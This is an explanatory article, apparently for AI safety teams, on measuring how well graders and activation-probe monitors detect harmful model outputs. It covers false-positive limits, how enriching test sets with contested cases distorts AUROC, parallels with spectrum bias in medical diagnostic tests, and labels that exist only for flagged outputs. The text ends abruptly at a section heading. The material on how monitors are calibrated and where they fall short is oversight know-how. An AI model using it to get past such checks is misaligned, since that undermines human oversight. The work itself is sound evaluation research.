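Some researchers prefer to set a limit on false alarms and report how many harmful cases a grader catches within that limit, because AUROC averages over every threshold. Many of those thresholds would flag a third or half of all harmless outputs, which makes them impractical for monitoring ordinary traffic.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that use a language model's internal activations to predict risky inputs or behaviour. Two had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but with thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate, they caught 64% and 72% of positive cases. A third, with an AUROC of 0.92, caught none of 38 positive cases, though Gao considers that too few for a firm conclusion.

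F1 can hide the same kind of difference. On the main benchmark that Ovalle and colleagues used, where 46% of requests were harmful, Iris had an F1 of 88.8% and DeepSeek 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of harmless requests, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful ones and DeepSeek 46.6%. Ovalle and colleagues attribute this gap to DeepSeek's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and leave little room to adjust the threshold. When the limit was 10%, the gap almost disappeared, with Iris catching 88.6% and DeepSeek 87.3%.

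The right limit on the false positive rate depends on the share of outputs that are harmful. If that share is 1%, a grader that catches every harmful output and flags 5% of the rest has a precision of only 17%. With a false positive rate of 1%, its precision would be 50%. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate for this kind of monitoring. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters, says that a false positive rate of 0.82% preserves its classifier's precision when spam is rare.

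A low limit on the false positive rate requires many harmless cases. Gao calculates that a team needs at least 59 independent ones to set a threshold and be 95% confident that its false positive rate is no higher than 5%. By the same formula, a 1% limit requires 299. The 100 safe records in each of *Workerville*'s validation sets would be enough for the 5% limit but not for the 1% limit. The harmless cases must also come from the same population as the harmless cases the grader will score in use, and a set chosen for disagreement fails that condition at any size.

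## How does over-sampling hard cases change AUROC?

Suppose two graders answer only yes or no, and a team keeps only the outputs on which they disagree. Exactly one grader is right about each output, so their accuracies on this set add up to 100%. Two equally good graders would score 50% each, however accurate they are on ordinary traffic. Most test sets with extra hard cases are less extreme, and a formula gives the change in AUROC for those.

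### Two graders that always disagree

Two graders that each make 200 mistakes on 10,000 outputs are both 98% accurate. If they share 120 of those mistakes, each also makes 80 that the other avoids, so they disagree on 160 outputs and each is right on half of them. Two graders that are both 70% accurate would also score 50% on the outputs where they disagree.

If one grader is better, testing both only on the cases where they disagree makes the gap between them look much larger than it is in use. If the first grader makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 cases of ordinary traffic and the second makes 300, their accuracies are 98% and 97%. If they share 120 of those mistakes, they disagree on 260 cases, and the first is right on 180 of them (69%) and the second on 80 (31%). If they share 180 mistakes, the figures are 86% and 14%, though their accuracy on ordinary traffic hasn't changed. Their scores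 on the disagreements therefore depend partly on how many mistakes they share, and a test set of disagreements contains none of those shared mistakes.

Larger panels have a looser version of the same limit. When five graders split three to two, as in the cases that *Omni-SafetyBench* sent to manual review, either three or two of them are right. The graders' average accuracy on such cases is therefore between 40% and 60%.

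The sum-to-one rule also applies to AUROC when two yes-or-no graders are scored only on outputs they disagree about. Such a grader gives one score to every output it flags and another to every output it passes, so its AUROC, with ties counting half, equals its balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity. For each harmful output, one grader catches it and the other misses it, so their sensitivities add up to one. Their specificities do too, because only one grader correctly passes each harmless output. Their AUROCs therefore add up to one, and at least one of them must be 0.5 or lower, which is no better than guessing.

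The AUROC of a grader that produces scores can vary more, because the grader can still rank outputs that received the same verdict. If the grader catches half of the harmful outputs in the set and passes half of the harmless ones, its AUROC can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

### A formula for mixed sets

Most enriched sets contain some easy cases too. To calculate AUROC for any mixture, divide the outputs into strata and define three quantities:

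- a_i is the share of harmful cases that are in stratum i.
- b_j is the share of harmless cases that are in stratum j.
- A_ij is the chance that a random harmful case from stratum i scores above a random harmless case from stratum j, with ties counting half.

In the random pairs that define AUROC, the harmful case comes from stratum i with probability a_i, and the harmless case, drawn independently, comes from stratum j with probability b_j. The chance of drawing that combination is a_i b_j, and the harmful case then wins with probability A_ij. Adding up all the combinations gives

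AUROC = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j A_ij.

Sudjianto and Liu (2025) prove this formula for any number of groups in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* and present it as the first formal decomposition of its kind. The two-group version appeared earlier in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on biased labels in medical data that refers readers to 2019 work by Kallus and Zhou.

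If a team samples at random within each stratum, enrichment changes the a's and b's but not the A_ij. Prevalence does not appear in the formula. For example, copying every harmless case ten times changes the prevalence but leaves each b_j the same.

The formula includes pairs that cross strata, so AUROC is not an average of the AUROCs within each stratum. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, give the extreme example of an invented score that ranks cases perfectly within each stratum but whose ranges don't overlap between strata. With two strata of equal size, each half positive, the overall AUROC is 0.75. With ten such strata, it is 0.55. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly warns that an overall AUROC of 0.5 can hide discrimination within subgroups.

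### A population of 10,000 outputs

In an invented population of 10,000 outputs, two graders agree on 9,500 (the clear cases) and disagree on 500 (the contested cases). Of these, 95 clear cases and 200 contested cases are harmful. To measure the AUROC of a third grader, which produces scores, a team samples 400 contested and 100 clear outputs, keeping the share of harmful outputs in each group the same as in the population. The sample therefore has 160 harmful and 240 harmless contested outputs, and 1 harmful and 99 harmless clear ones.

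| Harmful output | Harmless output | Chance that the harmful one scores higher | Share of pairs in the population | Share of pairs in the enriched set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 0.999 | 31.2% | 0.2% |
| Clear | Contested | 0.95 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Contested | Clear | 0.95 | 65.7% | 29.0% |
| Contested | Contested | 0.60 | 2.1% | 70.4% |

Multiplying each chance by its share and adding the results gives an AUROC of 0.958 in the population and 0.704 in the enriched set. The grader gives every output the same score in both. The difference comes almost entirely from the last row, which covers pairs of two contested outputs. These are the only pairs the grader often ranks wrongly, and their share rises from about one in fifty to more than two in three.

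Over-sampling contested cases changes AUROC mainly by changing the mix of harmless outputs. Contested cases already make up 68% of harmful outputs in the population, so enrichment can't raise that share by much, but it raises their share of harmless outputs from 3% to 71%. If the team enriched only the harmful outputs and sampled the harmless ones at random, AUROC would be 0.940, compared with 0.787 if it enriched only the harmless outputs.

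A team that chooses outputs before anyone labels them cannot change the two mixes separately. Movahhedrad and colleagues build this restriction into their analysis, because making a group more common changes its share of both the positive and the negative cases. In the invented population, the result depends on how much of the set is contested:

| Contested share of the set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 5% (the population) | 0.958 |
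| 20% | 0.912 |
| 50% | 0.822 |
| 80% | 0.704 |
| 100% | 0.600 |

The mix can change just as much in practice, even when nobody chooses the cases. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied automated verifiers, which check whether a model's answers meet a requirement. One verifier checked whether answers to maths problems were in the required format, but the audit measured how well its scores separated fully successful answers from all failures. Before the answering model was trained further, 16% of its failures were correctly formatted and the verifier's AUROC was 0.92. After training taught the model to use the format, 96% of the remaining failures were correctly formatted and AUROC fell to 0.51.

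The verifier's AUROC for separating successful answers from badly formatted ones barely changed, from 0.997 before the training to 0.995 afterwards. But nearly all the badly formatted answers had disappeared, and a format checker cannot detect the failures that remained.

### Case mix and the c-statistic

Medical statisticians have studied the same effect in models that predict whether a patient will become ill or die. They usually call AUROC the c-statistic and the variety of patients in a study its case mix. An obviously healthy patient is easy to rank below an obviously sick one, so a model's c-statistic tends to be higher when patients vary more.

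Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated patients whose risk depended on one characteristic. They fitted a model to one group of patients and tested it on others:

| Test population | Spread of the characteristic | Strength of its effect | Median c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 1 | 3 | 0.92 |
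| Narrower mix, same effect | 0.75 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Wider mix, weaker effect | 1.5 | 2 | 0.92 |

In the second row, the model's predictions are as valid as before, but its c-statistic is lower because the patients are more alike. In the third row, the model overstates the effect of the characteristic, but the c-statistic doesn't show this because the patients vary more. The greater variation offsets the weaker effect because the spread of patients' true risks depends on the spread of the characteristic multiplied by its effect, and that product is 3 in both the first and third rows.

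To separate these causes, Nieboer and colleagues recommend calculating the c-statistic that the model would have in the new population if its predicted probabilities were correct. The calculation uses the model's prediction for each patient to simulate whether the patient has the outcome, then measures how well the predictions rank the simulated outcomes. For the narrower mix, this benchmark was about 0.88, so the change in mix accounts for the whole fall. For the wider mix it was 0.96, and the difference between that and the observed c-statistic shows the fault in the model's predictions.

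They also applied the method to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Its c-statistic was 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. Two of those studies had nearly the same c-statistic for different reasons. In one, it was 0.68 and the benchmark was 0.69, so the patients were harder to tell apart. In the other, it was 0.69 and the benchmark was 0.77, so the model itself performed worse.

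A safety team could try the same calculation on a set of contested cases, but the benchmark is only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it. Many graders' scores aren't reliable probabilities of harm. Even if the scores are reliable in ordinary traffic, choosing outputs because another grader disagreed can change how often outputs with a given score are actually harmful.

The size of the effect depends on how much the mix changes. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites research on heart disease in which the c-statistic rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages.

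Choosing cases near a threshold can have a larger effect. In *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods*, Petraco, Dehbi and colleagues (2018) simulated a quick cholesterol test with almost the same measurement error in two samples. AUROC was 0.99 when patients' cholesterol levels varied widely and 0.89 when most were close to the cut-off for high cholesterol. Within each narrow band of cholesterol levels, the test was about equally accurate in both samples.

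Petraco and colleagues therefore suggest reporting accuracy for each band, which lets readers estimate overall accuracy for any mix of patients. This works because accuracy is an average over single cases. AUROCs for each band would not be enough to estimate overall AUROC, because they leave out every pair of patients from different bands.

### Harmless cases chosen to resemble harmful ones

Medical studies sometimes compare patients who have a disease with healthy people matched to them on age or another risk factor. Over-sampling contested harmless outputs is similar because it also selects negative cases that look like positive ones.

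In *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, Huang (2016) simulated a disease affecting 10% of people, a risk factor that was higher among patients, and a blood marker correlated with that risk factor. Matching healthy people to patients on the risk factor selects healthy people with unusually high marker values. With a correlation of 0.5, matching lowered one marker's measured AUROC from its true value of 0.76 to about 0.71. It lowered a useless marker's measured AUROC from its true value of 0.50 to about 0.43.

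A larger sample did not correct the bias. For the marker with a true AUROC of 0.76, the 95% confidence interval contained the true value in about 73% of simulations with 100 patients and 100 matched healthy people, but in fewer than 20% with 400 of each, because the interval narrowed around a biased estimate. Weighting each pair by how common such pairs are in the population removed nearly all of the bias.

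Matching can also make equally good markers look different. When two markers both had a true AUROC of 0.76, the one with a correlation of 0.5 with the risk factor appeared about four percentage points worse than the one with a correlation of 0.1. *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2012) gives examples in which matching reversed the ranking of two markers.

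Brentnall, Cuzick and colleagues, in *A concordance index for matched case-control studies with applications in cancer risk*, object that an AUROC that ignores matching "lacks interpretation", because it does not estimate the ROC curve for the population of interest. The same objection applies to an unadjusted AUROC from an enriched set. The 0.704 in the invented example is accurate for a mixture of four contested outputs to every clear one, but the grader will never be used on that mixture.

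### When enrichment raises AUROC

Matching lowered AUROC in all the published simulations of a single marker, but Huang notes that the bias can go in either direction. In the formula, AUROC falls if enrichment gives more weight to hard pairs and rises if it gives more to easy ones.

Including extreme harmful cases adds easy pairs. The team in the example could double the number of harmful outputs in its enriched set by adding 161 blatantly harmful ones. If each new output scored above 99.9% of the harmless ones, AUROC would rise from 0.704 to about 0.85. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. Most women there are either definitely pregnant or very unlikely to be, so the test would seem better than among women in general, some of whom are in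 the first days of pregnancy.

Contested cases can also raise AUROC if they are easy for the grader. Raters may disagree because one has a stricter threshold for harm, as seems to have happened in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*. A grader whose instructions settle the disputed point could still rank those outputs correctly. It might also misrank outputs that every person finds obvious, such as those containing sarcasm or slang.

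Over-sampling contested cases can raise AUROC if the grader ranks them more accurately than clear ones. Suppose human disagreement had defined the two strata in the population of 10,000, and the grader's chance of ranking a pair correctly was 0.98 when both outputs were contested, 0.95 when one was, and 0.90 when neither was. Its AUROC would be 0.935 in the population and 0.971 in the enriched set. Contested cases are certain to be harder for a grader only if they are selected based on what that grader finds hard. Disagreement between two other graders is weaker evidence that a case is hard for this one, and disagreement between people is weaker still.

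### What an AUROC of 0.704 leaves open

A reader who knows only that a grader scored 0.704 on an enriched set can't work out its AUROC in ordinary traffic, partly because that depends on how common contested cases are. A second population of 10,000 outputs might have 5,000 clear and 5,000 contested cases, with the same share of harmful cases in each stratum and the same four chances of ranking a pair correctly as the first. A team that drew 400 contested and 100 clear outputs from it would again get 0.704, and the two labelled sets would look the same. But the grader's natural AUROC would be 0.958 in the first population and 0.822 in the second.

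A second grader could also have an AUROC of 0.704 on an enriched set from the original population, but a natural AUROC of 0.848. This grader would have a 0.67 chance of ranking two contested outputs correctly, compared with 0.60 for the first grader. Its chance would be 0.78, instead of 0.95, when a contested harmful output is paired with a clear harmless one, and the other two chances would be unchanged. Its natural AUROC would be lower than the first grader's because it is worse at the kind of pair that makes up most of ordinary traffic.

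Cieślak and Łubiński work out how much a reader can infer from a single AUROC and the share of each kind of pair. By their method, the enriched set's AUROC is consistent with a chance of correctly ranking two contested outputs anywhere from 0.58 to 1, and with a natural AUROC anywhere from 0.02 to 0.99. The bottom of the second range would require an absurd grader that gives its highest scores to clearly harmless outputs. Under the more reasonable assumption that no kind of pair is harder than two contested outputs, the natural AUROC is between 0.704 and 0.991, which still includes both mediocre and excellent graders.

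Reporting separate AUROCs for clear and contested cases would help, but it would not be enough. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods of estimating how uncertain a language model is, using 11,019 of the model's answers from four question-answering tasks. On the half of the data reserved for confirmation, one method beat the other on every task in 239 of the 595 pairs. In 66 of those 239, the method that lost on every task would have had the higher overall AUROC under a different mix of the same tasks.

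The reversals arose because scores from different tasks were not comparable. When Movahhedrad and colleagues adjusted each method's scores to have similar distributions across tasks, all 66 reversals disappeared. Many had also depended on how the researchers defined a correct answer. In a separate test on images with four families of distortion, one method beat the other within every family in 15 of 18 comparisons. In all 15, the same method also won under every mix of families, so changing the mix did not reverse the ranking.

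A useful breakdown would therefore report all four kinds of pair in the invented example, including the two that combine a clear output with a contested one. It still would not show whether the population has 500 contested outputs or 5,000. To find out, the team would have to run the two graders that defined the strata on a random sample of traffic and count how often they disagree. This requires no human labels.

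## How much does the mix of patients change the accuracy of a medical test?

A different mix of patients can change a medical test's measured sensitivity or specificity by 30 percentage points or more. Medical researchers have studied this effect since the 1970s and now have evidence from thousands of studies.

### A cancer test that disappointed

Doctors once hoped to detect cancers of the colon and rectum by measuring a protein called carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA). As Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett recount in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, an early study found raised levels in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer and much lower levels in healthy people. When later studies included patients with earlier cancers and patients with other gut diseases, accuracy fell so far that doctors stopped using CEA for diagnosis and screening. They kept it only for monitoring patients already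 known to have colorectal cancer.

CEA was one of two examples that Ransohoff and Feinstein discussed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978. They argued that a study needs a broad spectrum of patients, both with and without the disease. Otherwise the test may seem better than it is at ruling the disease in or out.

Other researchers came to call this problem "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", because a test's performance really varies between groups of patients, and this can happen even in a study with no design flaw.

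### Severity and look-alikes

Sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is in the people who have it, and specificity depends on what the people without it have instead. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a chapter from a textbook by Newman and Kohn, works out what happens when a study includes too many patients of one kind:

| Patients over-represented | Sensitivity | Specificity |
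|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | Rises | Unchanged |
| Mild cases | Falls | Unchanged |
| Very healthy people | Unchanged | Rises |
| People with similar conditions | Unchanged | Falls |
| The most difficult cases, with and without the disease | Falls | Falls |

The last row is the closest to a validation set full of contested cases.

Testing for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach, illustrates the effect of severity. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) compared patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. Pathologists looked for the bacterium under a microscope, and a genetic test served as the reference. The pathologists found it in 100 of 104 infected Portuguese patients (96%) but only 63 of 95 infected Mozambicans (66%).

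Prevalence was above 90% in both groups, so it can't explain much of the gap. The same pathologists examined both sets of samples. Lunet and colleagues think the likely reason is that infections were lighter in Mozambique. Among infections that both methods detected, 21% were mild there, compared with 5% in Portugal. The laboratories also prepared the samples for the genetic test differently. If that test missed some infections in Mozambique, the pathologists' true sensitivity there was probably lower than measured.

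The UCSF chapter gives an example of look-alikes from prenatal scans, in which doctors use a missing nasal bone as a sign of Down syndrome. One study reported a specificity of 97.5% after leaving out 295 fetuses with other chromosomal abnormalities. The nasal bone was also missing in 95 of them. Including all 295 among the fetuses without Down syndrome makes that group less than 6% larger, but raises false alarms by 74%, from 129 to 224, and lowers specificity to 95.9%.

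Leaving out unclear results can have a larger effect. Two studies of bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg, totaling 146 patients, found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. A third study enrolled 183 patients in the order they arrived, required the doctor to give a verdict on every scan, however ambiguous, and found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Newman and Kohn suggest that the first two studies may have excluded ambiguous scans.

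### What a positive result means for different patients

Doctors often summarise a test with its positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Multiplying the odds of disease before a positive result by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. If the ratio differs between groups of patients, a positive result changes the odds by a different factor in each group.

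Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 3.8 in patients with a systolic blood pressure above 140 and 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure. For someone with a 20% chance of disease before the test, a positive result would raise the chance to 49% with the first ratio and 81% with the second.

*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) analysed results from 1,781 women who had a Pap smear, a test for abnormal cells in the cervix. Some were attending routine screening, and others had been referred to a clinic because an earlier smear was abnormal. Every woman also had the reference examination, so the study avoided the problem of checking only some patients' results, which the next section covers.

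| | Screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Prevalence | 5% | 62% |
| Sensitivity, routine reading | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity, routine reading | 94% | 60% |
| Positive likelihood ratio, routine reading | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| Sensitivity, blind reading | 75% | 89% |
| Specificity, blind reading | 92% | 77% |
| Positive likelihood ratio, blind reading | 9.0 | 3.9 |

In the referral clinic, about 79% of women with a positive routine reading had the disease. A doctor there who used the likelihood ratio from screening would have estimated 95%.

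The mix of women caused only part of the gap in specificity between the two settings. In the blind readings, where two pathologists judged each smear without knowing the woman's history and settled any disagreement, the gap shrank from 34 points to 15. Part of the original gap therefore probably came from what the pathologists knew about the women, although having a second reader may also have helped narrow it.

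Elie and Coste use "spectrum effect" for any change in sensitivity or specificity, and reserve "spectrum bias" for cases where the likelihood ratios change. In their analysis of the routine readings, age affected sensitivity or specificity but had no detectable effect on the likelihood ratios, while clinic setting affected both.

The distinction is useful for deciding whether a change matters to patients, but it can't be exact. Unless a test is useless, its two likelihood ratios, one for positive results and one for negative results, together determine its sensitivity and specificity, so a change in sensitivity or specificity must change at least one of the ratios. A finding of "no spectrum bias" means the change in the ratios was too small for the study to detect.

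### Clear cases and borderline cases

Comparing severely ill patients with healthy people can make a test look more accurate. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe an invented test for bacterial infection. In a study of patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and controls from an orthopaedic clinic, its sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In a study of the general population, they are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, 78% of positive results would be correct based on the first study's figures, and 50% based on the second's.

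Two reviews measured how much this design matters in published research. Both used the diagnostic odds ratio, which multiplies the odds that a test catches a diseased person by the odds that it clears a healthy one. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has odds of 4 to 1 for each, so its diagnostic odds ratio is 4 × 4 = 16.

*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) found that studies with a separate group of healthy controls reported diagnostic odds ratios three times as high as studies without one (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If sensitivity and specificity rose equally to produce that increase, each would appear to be 87% instead of 80% for the test in the example.

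*Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) examined 487 studies from 31 other meta-analyses. The last column below applies its results to the same 80% test.

| How the study chose patients | Compared with | Ratio of diagnostic odds ratios (95% interval) | Apparent sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases and healthy controls | One group of patients, tested before diagnosis | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) | 90% |
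| Other separate groups of cases and controls | One group of patients, tested before diagnosis | 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4) | 81% |
| Patients whom doctors had referred for the test | Patients with certain symptoms | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) | 74% |
| Extra patients likely to get a wrong result | No such selection | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.7) | 80% |

The figure of 4.9 is very uncertain because it comes from only five studies in two meta-analyses. The inflation was severe for a blood test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. The estimate from Lijmer and colleagues is more precise, and both reviews found inflation.

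Borderline patients should have the opposite effect. In Petraco and colleagues' simulated cholesterol test, described in the previous section, the positive likelihood ratio fell from about 24 when cholesterol levels varied widely to 4.4 when most people were near the cut-off. They point out that a sample of extreme cases and a sample of borderline cases can both have a prevalence of 50%, so reporting prevalence would not reveal the difference.

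Evidence from real studies is weaker, though the lower accuracy among referred patients fits the theory. Rutjes and colleagues suspect that doctors treat the most obvious cases without ordering the test and never refer people who are obviously well, which removes easy patients from both the sick and the healthy groups.

But the last row of the table, the closest match to deliberate over-sampling of hard cases, shows no average effect. Patients whom researchers expect to be difficult may therefore not lower a test's accuracy by much, and the same could be true of outputs that a safety team expects to be difficult for a grader. The result doesn't show that hard cases are harmless, because its interval, based on 43 studies, includes both a 40% fall and a 70% rise in the diagnostic odds ratio. That ratio can also miss a fall in sensitivity that accompanies a rise in specificity.

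### Accuracy and prevalence in thousands of studies

Few studies report the severity of every patient's disease, but most report prevalence, so researchers have used prevalence as a rough guide to the mix of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review that found a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of 23 meta-analyses. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. At that rate, specificity would be 4 to 20 points lower in a clinic with a prevalence of 45% than in one with 5%.

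The change was much larger for some tests. In CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% between the study with the lowest prevalence (25%) and the one with the highest (82%). Balanced accuracy changed much less, from 83% to 78%. A change in the mix of patients could produce this pattern, but so could doctors calling more scans positive where they expect more disease.

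A much larger body of evidence shows the same pattern. It comes from 6,909 studies in reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, and excludes studies that recruited cases and controls separately. Within each meta-analysis, the comparison divides studies into four groups by prevalence. The table applies the resulting odds ratios to a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest group:

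| Prevalence group | Odds ratio for sensitivity | Sensitivity | Odds ratio for specificity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 80% | 1 | 90% |
| Second | 1.17 | 82% | 0.74 | 87% |
| Third | 1.32 | 84% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Highest | 1.47 | 85% | 0.47 | 81% |

For this test, the false positive rate would almost double from the lowest group to the highest. Yet only 14 of the 92 Cochrane reviews discussed whether the mix of patients could affect accuracy, and only seven compared results by prevalence.

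The direction of the change varies by test. Across thirteen tests compared before and after patients saw a specialist, some were more sensitive or specific in primary care and others in specialist care. Researchers also disagree about whether sensitivity or specificity varies more. The review of 23 meta-analyses found a consistent trend only for specificity, while *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found that these sources generally affected sensitivity more.

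### Why prevalence is not the cause

As with graders, a change in prevalence alone leaves sensitivity and specificity the same, so something else must change with it.

Groups of patients often differ in how severe their disease is. The UCSF chapter compares iron deficiency in the United States and Tanzania. The condition is more common in Tanzania and probably more severe there, so signs such as pale skin should detect a larger share of cases. Malaria and HIV are also more common in Tanzania and can make children without iron deficiency pale, which lowers specificity.

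A test's sensitivity can also be lower where prevalence is higher. Where many men have blood tests for prostate cancer, doctors find more cases, but many of the extra tumours are too small to feel, so a physical examination misses a larger share of cases.

A simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues shows how one change in a population can alter prevalence, sensitivity and specificity together. Each person has a true level of some trait, such as blood glucose, and anyone above a fixed threshold has the disease. The test measures the trait with some error, so it makes most of its mistakes near the threshold. If the average level in the population rises, more people have the disease and a larger share of them are far above the threshold, so sensitivity increases. The people without the disease are now closer to the threshold on average, so specificity decreases.

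Changing the definition of the disease can have a similar effect. In a study of blocked leg arteries described in the UCSF chapter, researchers first counted a 50% blockage as disease and then required 70%. The stricter definition left fewer, more severe cases, so the test's sensitivity rose from 73% to 86%. Its specificity fell from 83% to 76% because the group without the disease now included people with substantial blockages.

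Some of the association may come from errors in the reference diagnosis. Suppose a test has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Researchers compare it with a reference that has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the two make their mistakes independently:

| True prevalence | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 88% |
| 50% | 85% | 76% |
| 90% | 89% | 38% |

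When the disease is rare, many of the people labelled ill under the reference standard are healthy. The test correctly gives most of them a negative result, but the researchers count those results as missed cases. When the disease is common, many of the people labelled healthy are ill, and the researchers count the test's correct positive results as false alarms.

*Examining the Association between Estimated Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Lu, Platt and Dendukuri, 2025) simulated 10,000 studies of 500 people each to separate these causes. With an imperfect reference standard, estimated prevalence had a correlation of about 0.86 with estimated sensitivity and between -0.94 and -0.98 with estimated specificity. With a perfect reference standard, both correlations were close to zero.

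They also simulated a test that worked less well for some patients than for others. When the reference was perfect and the share of such patients was unrelated to prevalence, accuracy and prevalence remained uncorrelated. When the trait that made the disease harder to detect also made patients more likely to have it, the correlation between prevalence and sensitivity was -0.60.

Either a change in the mix of patients or an imperfect reference could therefore explain the rising sensitivity and falling specificity in the 6,909 studies. Those studies show that accuracy figures often fail to transfer between settings, but they can't show how much of the change is due to the patients. Comparisons that use the same methods in two groups, such as the one in Portugal and Mozambique, are better evidence of the patients' effect, but there are far fewer of them.

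### Enriched image sets

Radiology researchers often enrich their image sets, as in the breast ultrasound study in the first section. Such studies can also inform regulators. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers the clinical studies that companies use to support applications for software that helps radiologists find abnormalities.

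An unusual mix of images matters less when the aim is to compare readers than when it is to estimate their accuracy in practice. The UCSF chapter discusses a contest in which computer programs and pathologists looked for breast cancer in the same 129 slides of lymph nodes, 49 of which contained cancer:

| Reader | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best program | 0.994 |
| Average of the five best programs | 0.960 |
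| One pathologist, who took 30 hours | 0.966 |
| Average of 11 pathologists, who took about two hours | 0.810 |

The contest's organisers gave little information about the patients, so the slides could have been easier or harder than those in ordinary practice. Newman and Kohn argue that this alone would not overturn the result. For that to happen, the slides would have to be unusually hard for people but easy for the programs, yet the pathologist who took 30 hours got almost all of them right. But they object to comparing the average of all the pathologists with the average of only the best programs.

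### Checking old figures in a new setting

Without diagnosing anyone, a clinic can sometimes discover that a test's published accuracy figures don't apply to its patients. von Schrottenberg, Toussaint and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons learned from applying established cut-off values of questionnaires*, tried this with two questionnaires that together screen for somatic symptom disorder, in which worry about physical symptoms disrupts a person's life. An earlier study at a specialist clinic, where 56% of patients had the disorder, recommended cut-off scores with a reported sensitivity of 69% and specificity of 70%.

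With those figures, the questionnaires would flag 30% of people without the disorder and 69% of people with it, so at least 30% of any group should test positive, however rare the disorder is. Only 9% of 420 ordinary patients in general practice did. The specificity in this group must therefore have been much higher than 70%, and von Schrottenberg and colleagues think the sensitivity was probably lower than 69%.

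A second pair of cut-offs, from hospital clinics in China, had a reported sensitivity of 68% and specificity of 80%. With these cut-offs, 23% of the patients tested positive, which is consistent with the reported figures if no more than about 15% of the patients had the disorder. Other combinations of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence would give the same result, so this doesn't prove the reported figures were right.

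A safety team can make the same check on a grader. If a grader flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in an enriched set but flags only 3% of all outputs in ordinary traffic, its false positive rate in ordinary traffic can't be much above 3%, because nearly all of those outputs are harmless. The check needs no human labels, but it doesn't estimate how many harmful outputs the grader misses.

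## What happens when only some outputs get a human label?

To estimate how many harmful outputs a grader misses, a team needs human labels on outputs that the grader passed. Many teams have none because they send people only the outputs that the grader flagged. Medical researchers call this partial verification, meaning that whether a case gets a reference label depends on a test result. Doctors often can't avoid it. A scan for spreading cancer shows them where to take a biopsy, but they don't know where to take one when the scan is clear, as de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011).

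### Labels on flagged outputs only

Suppose a grader flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, and people label all 500 and none of the rest:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Grader passes | unknown | unknown | 9,500 |

Precision is 400 out of 500, or 80%. Sensitivity is 400 divided by the number of all harmful outputs, which includes the unknown number that the grader missed. The same 500 labels are consistent with very different graders:

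| Harmful outputs among the 9,500 passed | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 99.0% | 0.87 |
| 400 | 50% | 98.9% | 0.62 |
| 3,600 | 10% | 98.3% | 0.18 |

Specificity changes little between these rows because most of the passed outputs are harmless in all of them. A team that knows harm is rare can therefore put narrow limits on specificity, but it needs the number of outputs the grader passed as well as the labels.

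Treating the 500 labelled outputs as an ordinary validation set gives absurd results. The grader's sensitivity would be 100% and its specificity zero, because it flagged all of them. Its F1 would be 0.89, which looks plausible but is higher than the F1 in any row of the table.

### The Begg-Greenes correction

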